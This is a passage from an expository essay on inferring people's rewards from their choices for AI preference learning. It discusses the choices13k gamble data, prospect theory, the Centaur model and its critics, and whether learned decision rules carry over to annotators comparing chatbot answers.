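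The instructions in that example told people to maximise the dollars they received. They would get 10% of the payoff as a bonus, or nothing if it was negative. Someone who cared only about her bonus would therefore treat a loss of \$1 and a loss of \$50 alike. The researchers knew every stated payoff, but for gambles with losses they couldn't be sure what people were trying to maximise.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed 9,831 of these problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They built each theory into a neural network that could learn any shape for the functions the theory leaves open but had to combine them as the theory requires. In the table, $x_i$ is a payoff, $p_i$ its probability, $u$ the function that gives the payoff's value to the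 person, and $\pi$ the weight the person puts on the probability. Accuracy is the share of unseen problems on which the model predicts the gamble most people chose.

| Model | How it predicts a choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Compares the gambles' values, $\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$ | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Compares $\sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$ | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | Takes all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and outputs a choice probability | 84.81% |
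| Mixture of theories | Blends two versions of $u$ and two of $\pi$, in proportions that depend on both gambles | 84.15% |

The learned $\pi$ exaggerated low and medium probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory, so Ana's doubling is an extreme case.

Allowing for context raised accuracy in predicting the majority choice by only 2.5 percentage points over prospect theory. But inferring a reward also requires the choice rate, and the improvement in predicting that was larger. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.0204 for prospect theory with learned functions and 0.0113 for the mixture of theories. The typical error in a predicted choice rate therefore fell from about 14 percentage points to 11.

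Most of the improvement came from letting the payoffs in one gamble change how people value the payoffs in the other. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) found something similar through an automated search for short formulas that fit choices13k. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. Its best formula transforms payoffs and probabilities much as prospect theory does, but then compares the gambles asymmetrically, focusing on each one's advantages.

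The most accurate model is awkward for a developer who wants to infer rewards, because it returns only the probability of choosing one gamble over another, not a value for each gamble. The mixture of theories is easier to interpret, but only one of its two utility functions gives losses extra weight. As Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would lead us to expect, the choices don't show whether people really mind losses that much or overreact to them in some problems.

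A rule fitted to a crowd may also describe individuals less well than it describes the crowd. When Peterson and colleagues adapted the mixture to individual participants, its squared error on their other decisions was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory, whereas its error in predicting the crowd's choice rates was 45% lower.

The learned rule also includes the online workers' carelessness. In some problems, one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. People in laboratory experiments nearly always picked the better gamble in these problems, but the online workers did so less reliably. A model trained on laboratory choices predicts choices13k much better with the added assumption that about 28% of the online workers guessed and the others chose less decisively than people in the laboratory.

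Applying such a rule to careful people would exaggerate their preferences. If they pick one answer 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap is 1.39. Treating 28% of their choices as guesses would imply that 92% of the remaining choices favour that answer, which raises the estimated gap to 2.40.

### One model for 160 experiments

Decisions between stated gambles are a small part of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover much more of it with a single model, Centaur. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as ordinary text, including each participant's instructions, choices and results. This collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses, adjusting only a small set of added parameters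 and leaving the original ones fixed.

They tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, then on experiments that differed more and more from its training data. The table gives the average loss per response, where lower is better. Psychologists had designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
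| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, after training on similar tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 for new participants means that it typically gave a 64% probability to the response a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. The result for logical reasoning is less impressive than the comparison with Llama suggests. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment also offered five, giving each a 20% probability would have produced a loss of 1.61, slightly lower than Centaur's.

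The comparison with cognitive models also favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, whereas this comparison used one set of parameters for all participants.

Their main criticism is that a model can predict a person's next choice from her earlier ones without behaving like her. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, because people rarely switch. But if it plays the game itself, it will keep choosing the first machine long after people would have switched.

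Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game with its own earlier choices as input. It switched machines less clearly than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched, although it was better than Llama at predicting the next choice. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model rather than people. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in the same game, Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar number of points. The teams measured different aspects of play, so both results may be correct.

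Inferring rewards is closer to the harder of these two tasks. Working out what the trip is worth to Ana requires knowing how her choices would differ if she valued it at \$50 rather than \$200. A model that predicts her next choice from the fact that she took the last three tickets doesn't contain that information, however accurate its predictions are.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depends on such patterns by removing information from its input in the four tasks on which it had done best. Given only the record of which keys a participant had pressed, Centaur still predicted the next key better than the cognitive models in two of the four tasks. It beat them in all four when the researchers removed only the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

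The result with the order to answer "J" is weak evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions, because it was trained to predict what people press, not to obey. The result with key presses alone is more serious for reward inference, since a prediction that doesn't use the options can't show how people value them. Centaur predicted better with the full text in every comparison, so it must use some of the information that the researchers removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that results on four tasks don't refute the general approach but do shift the burden of proof.

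Other critics doubt that Centaur describes human thinking at all. O'Grady (2025) reports objections that it can recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and that the same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. A developer might accept a model without a mechanism if it predicted how choices respond to rewards. But she would still have to decide which parts of its predictions reflect what people want, and Centaur has no component labelled "utility" to start from.

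### Language models that explain choices

A developer might instead use a language model to interpret people's choices, since its training text includes a great deal about human psychology. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Ryan Liu and colleagues compared people's choices between gambles with the predictions of several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They found that the predictions were closer to expected value than the choices were. Such a model would be liable to make the learner's mistake about Ana and infer that she values the trip at \$200.

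Human reviewers might not catch the mistake, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. In a second data set, where the task was to infer what somebody wanted from their choices, the language models' inferences correlated highly with people's. Agreement between a language model and a human judge therefore doesn't show that either has understood the person who made the choice.

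Training on human choices can remove much of the prediction error. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on choices13k. The model read a problem, wrote out its reasoning, and predicted what percentage of people would choose each gamble. Its main reward was one minus the difference between the predicted and actual shares. On unseen problems, the typical error fell from 26 percentage points to 12. Models trained to give the percentage without any reasoning had about the same error after training.

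The reasoning affected the predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave the trained model's reasoning to the untrained model, the untrained model's typical error fell to about 15 points. When they gave the untrained model's reasoning to the trained model, it did as badly as the untrained one had. The trained model's explanations mentioned expected value and risk aversion far more often than anything else. The researchers suggest that theorists should therefore pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour.

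To check whether the explanations depended on the data, the researchers replaced the human choices with synthetic ones in which everybody picks the gamble with the higher expected value. The model soon learned to calculate and compare expected values. But its explanations still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which had no part in producing these choices. The prompt still described the task as analysing human behaviour, which may have encouraged this.

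In another control, the synthetic choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had, with gambles that had fewer outcomes chosen more often. The model's reward rose towards 0.97 out of 1, so its predictions were nearly perfect, but the number of outcomes rose only from about 16th to 6th place among the reasons it gave. A language model can therefore predict choices very accurately while mostly giving the wrong reasons for them, and its explanations of real human choices may have the same fault. A developer who relied on those explanations to decide which bias to correct for could correct for one that people don't have.

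### Whether learned rules recover the right rewards

A learned rule that predicts choices well may not recover the rewards behind them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) by simulating agents moving around small grids, some of them short-sighted or overconfident. They trained a neural network to learn how an agent turned rewards into actions, then used it to infer rewards from the agent's behaviour.

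To separate an agent's wants from its mistakes, they had to assume that the agent plans the same way in every task. They also had to assume either that the learner knew the true rewards for some tasks or that the agent was close to optimal. The version with known rewards is the closest to what a developer would do with psychology experiments.

Learning the bias could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated planning, and the resulting error was much larger than the benefit. This problem may be smaller for a choice between two gambles or two chatbot answers, which requires no planning over many steps.

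In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell asked which decisions reveal the most about a person's preferences. They studied yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty and proved that preferences can be easier to identify when the person is less sure of the facts.

Suppose a doctor thinks that missing an infection is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If $q$ is the probability of infection, she should treat when

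$$4q>1-q,$$

that is, when $q$ is above 20%. If tests always gave her a certain diagnosis, she would treat everyone who was infected and nobody else, as would a doctor who thought missed infections 40 times as bad. Her decisions would reveal nothing about how she weighs the two mistakes. If she treats a patient whose risk is 25% but not one whose risk is 15%, an observer can infer that the ratio is between 3 and 5.7. More patients with risks near 20% would narrow this range.

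The observer has to know what probabilities the doctor acts on. If she perceives a 10% risk as 20%, as Ana might, she will start treating at 10%. An observer who assumes she acts on the actual risk will infer that she thinks a missed infection is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she really thinks it is four times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some imperfect decision-makers, such as people who ignore part of the evidence but make the best decision they can with the rest. Their mathematical results don't show how well the method works when people distort probabilities in ways nobody has measured.

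No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a choice rule to a large set of human choices, used it to infer rewards from other choices, and compared the results with the true rewards. Recent work mostly tests predictions of choices. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), for example, AI agents developed theories from experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants. The finding that such theories can generalise to people is based on predicting choices in ten human experiments, so it doesn't show whether the theories would recover what people value. The delivery experiment by Knox and colleagues did compare inferred rewards with the true ones, but on a small scale.

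### From gambles to chatbot answers

A rule learned from gambles would have little direct use for most comparisons of chatbot answers. Much of what choices13k adds to simpler theories concerns how people respond to stated probabilities and amounts of money. An annotator comparing two goldfish poems sees neither, so a correction for how people weight probabilities would not apply.

Risk matters when annotators judge an AI agent that might, in rare cases, delete somebody's files. But they usually learn about such risks by watching the agent rather than reading a percentage. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn about gambles by sampling the outcomes tend to choose as though they underweight rare events, the opposite of what they do when they read the probabilities.

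Correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than not correcting. Suppose Ana has learned about the 5% chance by watching many draws, and treats it as 2.5%. The ticket for her \$100 trip is then worth \$2.50 to her. A learner that assumes expected value will infer that the trip is worth \$50. One that uses the 10% weight from experiments with written gambles will infer \$25.

The probability weights may also depend on the outcome. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that people distort probabilities more when the outcome stirs their emotions than when it is cash. This casts doubt on using cash experiments to infer how much people value a trip, and even more doubt on using them to infer how much people mind a cruel reply.

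Context effects are more likely to carry over to text, because they don't depend on numbers. A reward model gives each poem a single score, which can't predict how the poem will fare against every rival if people judge it partly by the poem beside it. Peterson and colleagues show that such effects are substantial for gambles. They may differ in size or direction for text, and they would be harder to measure. Even for gambles, which a few numbers describe completely, the context-dependent network needed thousands of problems to outperform simpler theories.

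The data in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) fall between numerical gambles and ordinary text. A language model rewrote numerical gambles as descriptions that avoid stating the payoffs or probabilities, and about 31 people made each of 1,000 choices between them. Because the researchers knew the gamble behind each description, they could check whether a rule learned from numbers still predicts choices when people have to judge the payoffs and probabilities from words.

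One experiment in Psych-101 is more like comparing two answers. Participants chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked a language model to explain the choices, then improved the explanation by examining cases that Centaur predicted well and the explanation did not. The resulting formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. In this formula, people combine two shortcuts by counting the positive ratings and giving extra weight to the most reliable expert. An annotator might count an answer's good points and give extra weight to accuracy, but she would have to find those points in the text herself. She would also be judging on behalf of other people, whereas choices13k is nearly all about what people choose for themselves.
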